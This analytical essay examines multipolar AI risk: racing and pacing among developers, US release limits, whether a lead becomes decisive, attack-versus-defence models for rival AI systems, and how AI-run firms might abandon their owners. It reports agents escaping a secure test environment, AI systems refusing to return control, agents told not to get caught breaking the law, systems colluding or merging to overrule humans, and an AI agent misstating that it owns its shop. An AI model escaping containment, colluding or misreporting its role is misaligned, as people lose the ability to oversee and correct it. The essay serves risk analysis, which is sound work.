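
Anthropic then slowed down on its own, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as a voluntary start on what a proposed law would require. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

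Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a critic of the race compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison seems fair for the 14-day wait, but the six-week delay in pretraining is more substantial because it could be a large part of a lead that lasts only a few months.

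The racing model would predict this delay from a leader that can see its rivals. Such a leader can use some of its lead for safety, but it has less lead to use as the runner-up gets closer. The delay isn't evidence that rivals can coordinate. The disadvantage of delaying may also have been smaller than the theory assumes. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's prices are weak evidence and the essay contained other news.

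OpenAI has also paused training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It did so after the attack on Hugging Face and, Fortune reported, again in September after its agents escaped from another secure test environment. A company has its own reasons to stop after an accident, but these pauses still count against any story in which competition makes it impossible for a developer to pause.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. It works best for practices that attract staff without delaying products much, so it probably can't replace an agreement on pace.

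### Government limits on releases

The US government has shown more power over the leading developers than those developers have shown over one another. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a June 2 order under which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order created no licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*.

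Ten days later, the administration banned foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the meantime, it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

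Accounts differ on how much control the government kept. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites unnamed sources saying that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

All these measures concerned who could use a model, and none stopped a company from training a stronger one. But they suggest that the American developers are not fully independent, at least for releases, because one government can overrule them all. If that government wanted a slowdown, it could also impose one without the antitrust problem.

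A race between the United States and China would remain. In the price model, agreement is easiest between two rivals, but these governments are probably more hostile to each other than American companies are, and neither has inspectors in the other's data centres. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes an agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help with accidents but would not reveal a secret training run.

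### Few developers, many customers

A single vendor could supply every firm in the Production Web, so the number of developers mainly affects how fast competitive erosion happens and whether anyone can stop it.

Competition between developers makes automation cheaper. The OECD estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. In the Production Web or gradual disempowerment, lower prices would lead firms to replace managers and workers sooner. A single developer could charge more, which would probably slow the process. The effect of lower prices on firms' total bills is less certain, because AI agents process much more text for each task than earlier systems did.

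A second developer also makes it much harder to withdraw a dangerous product. The suspension in June showed that a vendor can cut off its customers overnight. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that cybersecurity and technology companies were frustrated. If even one rival sells something nearly as good, such customers can switch, and the vendor loses revenue without stopping much automation.

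The captured-sensors story, with its military rivalry, needs only one developer in each rival state.

One advantage of having few developers is that they could coordinate more easily than their customers. In the Production Web, perhaps five developers would have to agree not to sell software that replaces managers, whereas thousands of firms would have to agree not to buy it. But each developer would lose sales, and American courts might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Customers might also turn to an open-weight model that no developer could withdraw.

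## Would a world of many comparable developers stay that way?

The multipolar stories depend on power staying divided until people can no longer recover control. In the Flash Economy, that point comes after little more than a year, but Christiano guesses that the changes in his captured-sensors story would take 3 to 30 years. The slower the story, the more time one developer or AI system has to pull away from the rest. If the chance of this were 10% each year, the probability that power was still divided would be 90% after one year, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty. The 10% is invented, and people who have thought about the question disagree on whether the real figure is tiny or large.

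### Can a gradual takeoff produce one winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive lead without any sudden jump in AI. A lead is decisive if it would let its holder take over the world, whether or not the holder tries.

He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At any time since that revolution began, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. At AI's faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough, and technology projects quite often have leads that long. A leader can also keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish, so its lead could grow even if the rest of the world combined made more discoveries.

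Britain tried to keep its inventions to itself but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them abroad. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, since it would have to protect only its own secrets, and only for a few years instead of decades.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he later withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its nearest rival discovers 10 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

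Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time gap becomes much smaller.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of that length would be decisive and that such leads are reasonably common. He also guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major state could pull ahead like this but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could take control of the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

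Christiano also objected that a project that keeps its innovations to itself will fall behind, because it needs other people's private innovations and gets them through trade. This is less of a problem for a company that can sell access to its AI without revealing how the AI works. The leading developers now earn much of their money this way.

### When is a one-year lead worth a hundred?

Clarke and Martin compared two extremes in the comments on their 2021 posts. If AI progress speeds up a hundredfold and nothing else changes, a developer with a one-year lead is as far ahead as one with a hundred-year lead would be today. But if all of society speeds up equally, getting one year ahead becomes as hard as getting a hundred years ahead is now.

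A simple formula covers the cases in between. If a developer is *L* years ahead today, progress speeds up by a factor of *a*, and rivals catch up faster by a factor of *b*, then

value of the lead, in years of today's progress = L × a ÷ b

| Progress speeds up by | Catching up speeds up by | A one-year lead shrinks to | Its value at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | One year (no change) | 100 years |
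| 100 | 10 | About 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 | 100 | About 4 days | 1 year |

Clarke and Martin expected something between the extremes, because sharing and stealing ideas depend on people and institutions, which AI speeds up less than it speeds up research. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought this difference probably makes a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect he had missed.

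If his figure of 30 years is right, a developer with a one-year lead would need AI to speed up its progress 30 times as much as it speeds up rivals' catching up. With a three-month lead, which is closer to the gap between the top American companies, it would need 120 times. That seems implausible if rivals have similar AI to help them make the same discoveries, but less so if the leader keeps its best system to itself. The 30-year figure could also be badly wrong. Clarke and Martin pointed out that Hitler controlled almost none of the world's resources in 1920 and was conquering much of Europe twenty years later.

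### Attack time, defence time and lag time

Even a short lead could be decisive if attacks are fast enough. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two power-seeking AI systems. The first wants to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second wants to protect itself. The main parameters are:

- attack time (*A*), which the first system needs to plan and carry out its attack
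- defence time (*D*), which the second needs to prepare a complete defence
- lag time (*L*), by which the second system starts developing later than the first

Both systems also need the same takeoff time, *T*, to become capable of attack or defence. The first can therefore attack at *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from *L* + *T* + *D*. Since *T* appears on both sides, it cancels, and one system wins if

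A < L + D

A slow takeoff therefore doesn't protect anyone by itself. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses, because it started later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical examples. In the first, with an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. In the second, with a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. But both examples assume that the durations are known to within a few days. If the standard deviations of lag and attack time in the second example were nine days instead of three, the chance would rise to about 17%.

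Nobody knows how long a real attack would take. Work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because the flaw a defender finds is probably not the one the attacker finds. The advantage may move to the defender once it can find and fix nearly every flaw, which very capable AI might be able to do.

The later versions of the model let the systems choose. If *W* is the value of winning, *N* of not attacking and *F* of attacking and failing, an attack is worthwhile when its chance of success is more than

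(N − F) ÷ (W − F)

For example, if *W* is 100, *N* is 60 and *F* is 50, a system should attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation and lost trade reduce *F* to 0, it should attack only if that chance is above 60%. Systems also have more reason to defend themselves when they don't know who is ahead.

More rivals make a single winner less likely, because an attacker has to beat them all. An attacker with an 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would beat all five about 33% of the time if the results were independent. If the rivals shared a security flaw, the chance could stay close to 80%. A world with many nearly identical AI systems might therefore be easier to conquer than one with a few dissimilar systems.

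Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. They argue that if each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single superintelligence would leave people with a 10% chance of having an aligned system, whereas with a large number of systems they can expect a tenth to be aligned. This argument assumes that alignment varies from system to system. If the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, as Hubinger expected, having more of them gives people no such protection. People could also die in a war between the systems.

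### How separate systems could become one

Power can also become concentrated without a conflict. Several AI systems could make an unbreakable agreement, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. If the result could overrule everyone else, the world would be unipolar, however many systems had taken part.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly leave bargaining out of their models. Their two reasons for this come from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would. States have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain.

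The problem of trust is worst when one side is growing faster. Suppose two evenly matched systems are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the rest. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better than war. But suppose one system would have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. War would then be worth 72 to it, so it would break any agreement that gave it less. An agreement that gave it 72 would leave only 28 for the other, which would rather fight now and expect 40. No split works unless something stops the faster-growing system from breaking the agreement later.

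AI systems might solve this problem better than states do, for example by inspecting each other's code or handing their resources to a successor that each has checked. But it is unclear whether inspection could reveal a hidden goal, since people can't yet reliably find hidden goals in the models they train.

The three DAOs in the Flash Economy divide territory but remain separate and armed, so the world is still multipolar. A DAO that found a way through the others' defences could start the contest again. Whether the DAOs divide territory or merge hardly matters for people, since the agreement leaves them out. The coup after the automation cascade is closer to a merger. Kokotajlo pictures powerful AI systems forming a new coalition that replaces human rule, though the coalition could later fall apart.

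States could also agree to merge their AI projects. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how rivalry over AI might end, describes nuclear powers agreeing to build one superintelligence together, in a single complex of data centres that all of them can inspect. The essay calls this outcome multipolar because no nation can dominate the others. But it is unipolar if we count AI systems instead of nations, and a hidden flaw in the one system would affect everyone.

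The essay argues that the coming period of rapid shifts in power between nations can't last long, because nations that gained a decisive lead would probably use it to secure their future influence. The period could end in dominance by one nation, in catastrophe, or in divided power that lasts at least until the end of the century. The essay gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control, and a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. It gives a one-third chance that the project tries for a shared outcome, and a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a unipolar world that avoids catastrophe, a 25% chance of a multipolar world that does, and a 58% chance of catastrophe. Six-sevenths of the chance of catastrophe comes from cases where the project tries for sole control. These estimates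 are one person's guesses, and the claim that nations would use a decisive lead is open to question. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own, although it might not have had enough bombs to succeed.

### Are the leading developers converging?

Recent results suggest that the top developers are close in capability. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of its own algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its work, so the model can't have copied OpenAI's published proof. The two companies' unreleased models were therefore probably of similar strength in mathematics. But both may have been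 strong enough for months, so the close dates don't show that they reached that level at the same time. A company could also match its rival in mathematics and still be ahead in cyberattacks or AI research.

The lead has also changed hands. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Google DeepMind took the top score in March 2025 and again in November, and OpenAI took it back after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. By November 2026, Anthropic was slightly ahead. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 didn't score quite as high as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

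*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI by making the same advance later. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both companies sped up because of the same training method, a rival needed about a year to copy a major breakthrough. That lead was not long enough to be decisive, but a year's lead might be if progress were much faster.

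OpenAI's data might be evidence that a leading developer could pull further ahead. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how badly 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen text from the company's code after the first stage of training. This error, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If useful progress had sped up as much and rivals were no quicker at catching up, a three-month lead would now be equal to about 21 months of progress at the old pace.

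However, the data don't show that OpenAI is leaving its rivals behind. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This fits with a point Mowshowitz (2026) makes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also warns that scores are hard to compare between developers because they use different data and divide up text differently.

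*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, has since published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Broader measures of ability don't show OpenAI's sudden change of pace. Researchers at METR, where Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also work, hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

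Computing power gives a better reason to expect divergence, although between the top two developers and everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In what it calls a naïve illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

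20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

This gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. If the two were the same size, each would pass 30% of the world's compute in just under four years. Kokotajlo's threshold for a decisive lead was 30% of the relevant research, not of compute, but research depends heavily on compute.

The growth in this illustration can't continue for long, because the two firms' compute would exceed the world's total before the end of the sixth year. Well before then, they would have to grow more slowly or get chipmakers to expand production faster. Epoch AI estimates that, once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates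 economic growth.

The illustration doesn't produce a single winner either. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing faster. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI. If the two leaders kept pace with each other while the others fell behind, power would still be divided, but between only two developers, each with one rival left to overtake, attack or merge with.

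## Why would firms run by AI stop serving their human owners?

The automated companies in the Production Web have human shareholders and boards to the end, yet the companies use up the air and water these people need. When Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, several AI safety researchers asked him how the owners could end up with so little from their own firms.

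Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, thought the management software in the story had failed in the ordinary way, by not pursuing its users' goals. If so, aligning each system with its user would prevent the disaster. Critch asked for an example of a decision that showed misalignment, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made the same decision.

Christiano questioned why a firm aligned with its shareholders would roughly maximise production, as the story says each firm does. Competition forces firms to produce efficiently and reinvest, but an aligned firm would do this too, and would automate just as fully and trade with the same partners. Competition doesn't determine what a firm does with the proceeds. People already compete in markets, and most of what they make eventually goes towards things that people want.

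He also asked what an aligned AI chief executive would do as its company stopped benefiting anyone. It could explain the problem to the board. If water were running out, it could work as hard to secure water for its owners as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

Another commenter replied that even today's firms aim for a high share price, which is different from the welfare of their shareholders. A firm can raise its share price while polluting the air its shareholders breathe. This supports Critch's argument a little, but it explains ordinary harm better than extinction, because shareholders whose survival was at risk would presumably stop caring about the share price.

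### Boards that stop checking

Critch answered that the board would already have given up the meetings where such a conversation could happen. At first, the AI chief executive checks in regularly, and the board's corrections keep it close to what the board wants. But firms without these meetings are faster, so the board tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

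The AI follows instructions throughout, so Critch called it highly but not perfectly aligned. Christiano called it misaligned because he thought a system that keeps people happy with each decision, while drifting further from what they really want, was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

This disagreement is partly about a word and partly about a prediction. A good trustee can manage a child's inheritance for ten years without weekly meetings. If AI systems can be trusted in the same way, boards lose little by dropping the check-ins. If the systems drift whenever nobody corrects them, each board has to choose between speed and control, and competition favours speed. One commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work a check-in takes. On this view, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team could do the check-in within a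 couple of days, but seriously misaligned if it took a large part of the effort that went into training.

Critch expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors. Keeping people alive in an economy full of such systems might require a much higher standard of reliability, and no single company would gain by meeting it.

Christiano also thinks that owners could lose control, but he blames misalignment. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing happens. This person can't work out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. Taking the work back from AI systems would be hard because nobody else could do it as efficiently. If there were 10 billion people and 100 billion equally capable AI systems, the systems could also refuse to give it back.

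### One error in ten thousand

Critch had a more general objection to calling systems simply aligned or misaligned. He noted that 1 to the power of a million is still 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If AI systems made a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being right, there would be almost no chance that all of them were right.

This would make disaster almost certain only if the errors were independent and every one were fatal, and neither is likely. If all the errors came from one shared flaw that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing, the chance of any error would stay at 1 in 10,000, however many decisions the systems made. If the errors were independent but only one in 10,000 was fatal, people would have about a 99% chance of surviving a million decisions. Critch was only warning against rounding numbers up to 1, so the figure isn't an estimate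 of risk.

The figure could also describe gradual decay. Suppose a firm keeps 99.99% of its concern for people each time it hands over a decision or upgrades its software. After 10,000 such steps it would have about 37% left, and after a million almost none. This is closer to Critch's story, in which each board accepts a slight loss, but the calculation assumes that nothing restores what was lost. Critch considered whether systems that were aligned well enough would correct their own remaining faults, but he doubted that many would start close enough to perfect for this to work.

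Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but objected that the firms in the story eventually deliver nothing to their shareholders and so aren't even approximately aligned with them.

### Could aligned systems arrange the cooperation?

Critch described the Production Web as a failure of bargaining between boards. Kosoy replied that if each AI system is aligned with its owner, the owners can ask their systems to design an agreement. The systems might even alter themselves to cooperate better, if they thought their rivals might do the same. She wanted more research on this, but thought that the problem of cooperation might reduce to aligning each system with one owner.

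This argument works best late in the story, when AI negotiates better than people do. Boards give up their check-ins earlier, when a system might be good enough to run a company but not to design a treaty. The systems would also have to verify that their rivals had changed, since any firm could gain by pretending.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion in 2021, and China more than $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion worldwide. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn political leaders that the leaders themselves were going to die. There are few enough major powers to make a deal feasible, and they could slow down and still stay ahead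 of everyone else. Shulman accepted that this might change if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the superpowers.

Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. By 2024, in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

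Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes leaders in a major war who think that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse. They might reasonably take the gamble, and the result could be extinction even if the AI were perfectly loyal and its forecast honest. This seems to be one of the more plausible ways for aligned AI to end in catastrophe, but it depends on the fear of defeat in war, and a company board that is losing market share has much less reason to risk everyone's lives.

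### What does it cost to care for people?

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought firms that ignored human values might gain a decisive advantage early on. Christiano thought the advantage was far too small to be decisive.

A simple model shows what their disagreement depends on. Two firms start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows at a continuous rate *g*. The other spends a share *h* of its growth on people, so it grows at *g* × (1 − *h*). After *t* years, the second firm's size compared with the first is

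relative size = exp(−g × h × t)

Here exp(*x*) means about 2.718 to the power of *x*. A firm with a rate of 0.3 grows about 35% a year, and one with a rate of 3 becomes about 20 times larger every year.

| Growth rate (*g*) | Share spent on people (*h*) | Years (*t*) | Relative size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 100 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 100 | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 10 | 74% |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 5% |

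Faster growth only brings the same results sooner. In every row, the firm that spends nothing on people grows about ten trillion-fold, so the outcome depends on how much the other firm spends on them. In a less extreme example, Christiano estimated that if he saved 95% of his income while the average person saved 99%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. By this formula, it would fall by only about 31%.

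The second firm also doesn't need to spend a constant share of its growth, because people don't need ten trillion times as much food. If it instead spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 10% of its first-year growth, that amount soon becomes trivial, and the firm never falls below 90% of its rival's size.

Feeding people would slow a firm's growth only slightly, but keeping them in charge could slow it much more. If regular check-ins halved a firm's growth rate, *h* would be 50%, and the firm would be 1% of its rival's size by the time the rival had grown 10,000-fold. Critch's argument therefore depends much more on whether AI needs constant supervision than on whether firms can be kind to people and still compete.

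A firm that falls behind isn't necessarily poor. The firm that ends up at 5% of its rival's size has still grown more than 500 billion-fold. Its owners are in danger only if the rival can seize their property, defeat them in a war or outbid them for something scarce, such as land.

The model leaves out taxes, law and treaties, which could protect people. If a government taxed both firms equally to support people, the selfish firm would lose its advantage. Christiano pointed out that existing taxes transfer far more from high savers to low savers than this effect would. Governments could also require every firm to leave enough clean water. But countries compete for firms, as they do in version 1c of the story, so they might need treaties to keep such rules in place. The model also leaves out investors, who could speed up the process by moving their money to the faster-growing firm long before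 it became much larger.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how selfish firms would get ahead. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One of them develops a business subculture that cares only about power. This subculture changes things too gradually to alarm anyone, and it makes the culture around it more productive. To keep up, the other culture develops a copy. The two subcultures cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing, and together they overwhelm both of the original cultures.

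Christiano didn't see why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who want it for some other purpose and invest just as much. He also doubted that the subcultures would cooperate, since an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would lose out to one that charged for them. Critch replied that automated firms could offer each other better terms whenever both would benefit. Human-run firms can do that too, so his reply doesn't explain why production would be easier to bargain over than human survival.

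Rohin Shah thought the Production Web story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. The story therefore depends more on a failure of alignment than its emphasis on competition suggests.

### What happens to people who own nothing?

Even a perfectly loyal firm is loyal only to its owners, and most people own few shares or none. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is mainly about why institutions serve everyone else. Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, summarises the answer by saying that, to the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

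In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so people are both the main producers and the main customers. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people need. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so workers might feel secure at the time they most need to bargain.

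States also depend on people, both as taxpayers and as soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue can often listen less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. Ideas that spread between AI systems would have no such limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

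Using one institution to fix another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem, but people then depend on a state that no longer needs them. The tax that protects people in the cost-of-caring model works only as long as someone makes the state keep collecting it and paying it out.

All of this could happen even if the AI systems were obedient and identical, as long as many firms and states were under pressure to replace people.

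Owners might lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. The example therefore supports what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but have less and less influence, rather than absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. To argue for absolute disempowerment, the paper relies on other mechanisms, such as AI systems outbidding people for land and energy.

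The weakest part of the argument may be the claim that people are treated well mostly because they are useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many countries spend heavily on them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners can vote in states that still need workers, and that Norway still needs its people. No country has yet been able to do without its people entirely, so the evidence can't settle this.

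*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* may be too optimistic about the present, because it assumes that institutions now serve people well enough to notice problems and correct them. If public understanding has already deteriorated too far for that, the remedies that *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes might fail from the start.

*Why do we need social singularity?* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and fear of AI could similarly lead to mass movements or social conflict before AI had replaced many people. The essay calls such a break, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social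 singularity".

This criticism is too strong, because the paper does discuss whether people would notice and resist. It argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that states could use AI to stop protests before they started. But the criticism is right about timing, because people have the most power to resist at the beginning, when firms and governments still need them. It is less clear whether they would use that power, since wages might still be rising.

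Zvi Mowshowitz defends the paper's conclusion in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, even if developers align AI with its users, and he thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. But under the cost-of-caring model, humanity could survive a voluntary handover if AI systems remain loyal and property stays secure. His conclusion therefore requires AI systems to become disloyal, property to become insecure, or the owners of AI to stop caring what happens to everyone else.

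### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection could also lead AI systems to stop serving people. Selection occurs, in biology or elsewhere, whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

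In his example, most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, but a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind can do everything the first can, and occasionally something more profitable. Suppose the second kind starts as 1% of all agents, and its ratio to the first kind grows by 5% each time companies choose which agents to copy. It would become the majority after about 95 rounds, which would take about eight years if companies chose monthly, or three months if they chose daily.

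Variety matters much more to Hendrycks's argument than to *Gradual Disempowerment*. If every agent were equally scrupulous, selection couldn't favor the less scrupulous ones. Hendrycks says that selection will be strong if AI systems are numerous and varied, adapt quickly or face intense competition. He expects variety because armies, companies and individuals want different things. Variety is possible even though today's models are similar, because two companies can give the same model different instructions.

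Hendrycks argues that competition limits people's freedom to choose which AI systems to copy, because a company that picks safer but less profitable agents will lose to one that doesn't. This is his reply to the objection that people could select for friendly AI systems, much as breeders have with dogs, which are mostly friendly.

But if this reply is right, owners are better protected than everyone else, because a company has much more reason to get rid of an agent that steals from it than to get rid of one that cheats the public on its behalf. Selection better explains why AI-run firms might harm outsiders than why they would abandon their owners. The danger to owners comes from traits that they can't see or can't easily act on. An agent that only appears useful may spread as widely as one that is, and companies are less likely to switch off an agent if doing so would disrupt their business.

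Variety could also protect people. Hendrycks suggests that many AI systems with different goals could join together to restrain any that became dangerous. He calls this coalition an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. It would work only if no system were stronger than all the others combined, and if the coalition didn't turn against people. He therefore wants it to remain dependent on humans, though he expects selection to work against that dependence too.

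He also tells an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable. A trustworthy developer creates safe AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to build their own. AI systems would then vary too little for selection to have much effect, but any flaw the developer missed would be in nearly every system in the world.

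## Can AI systems own and run firms today?

An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that sells candles, books and art prints, but does not own it. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the staff. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up the shop as an experiment in April 2026. It also formally employs the two workers Luna hired, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Luna nevertheless told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," and the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as owner.

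The multipolar stories often blur the same distinction. An AI system could have any of four roles in a firm:

- advising, where the system makes recommendations and a person decides
- operating, where the system makes the everyday decisions but someone can overrule or replace it
- controlling assets, where the system can spend, move or withhold the firm's money and property, and nobody can easily stop it
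- owning, where the law treats the system as the holder of the shares or property, with a right to the profits

| Story | Roles AI needs | Who owns the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Measured goals | Advising and operating | People |
| Automation cascade | Operating, then controlling assets after the breakdown | People, until the takeover |
| Captured sensors | Operating, then controlling assets by force | People, until the takeover |
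| Production Web | Advising, then operating, then controlling assets | Human shareholders, to the end |
| Flash Economy | Controlling assets almost from the start, and buying companies | The DAOs, or someone acting for them |
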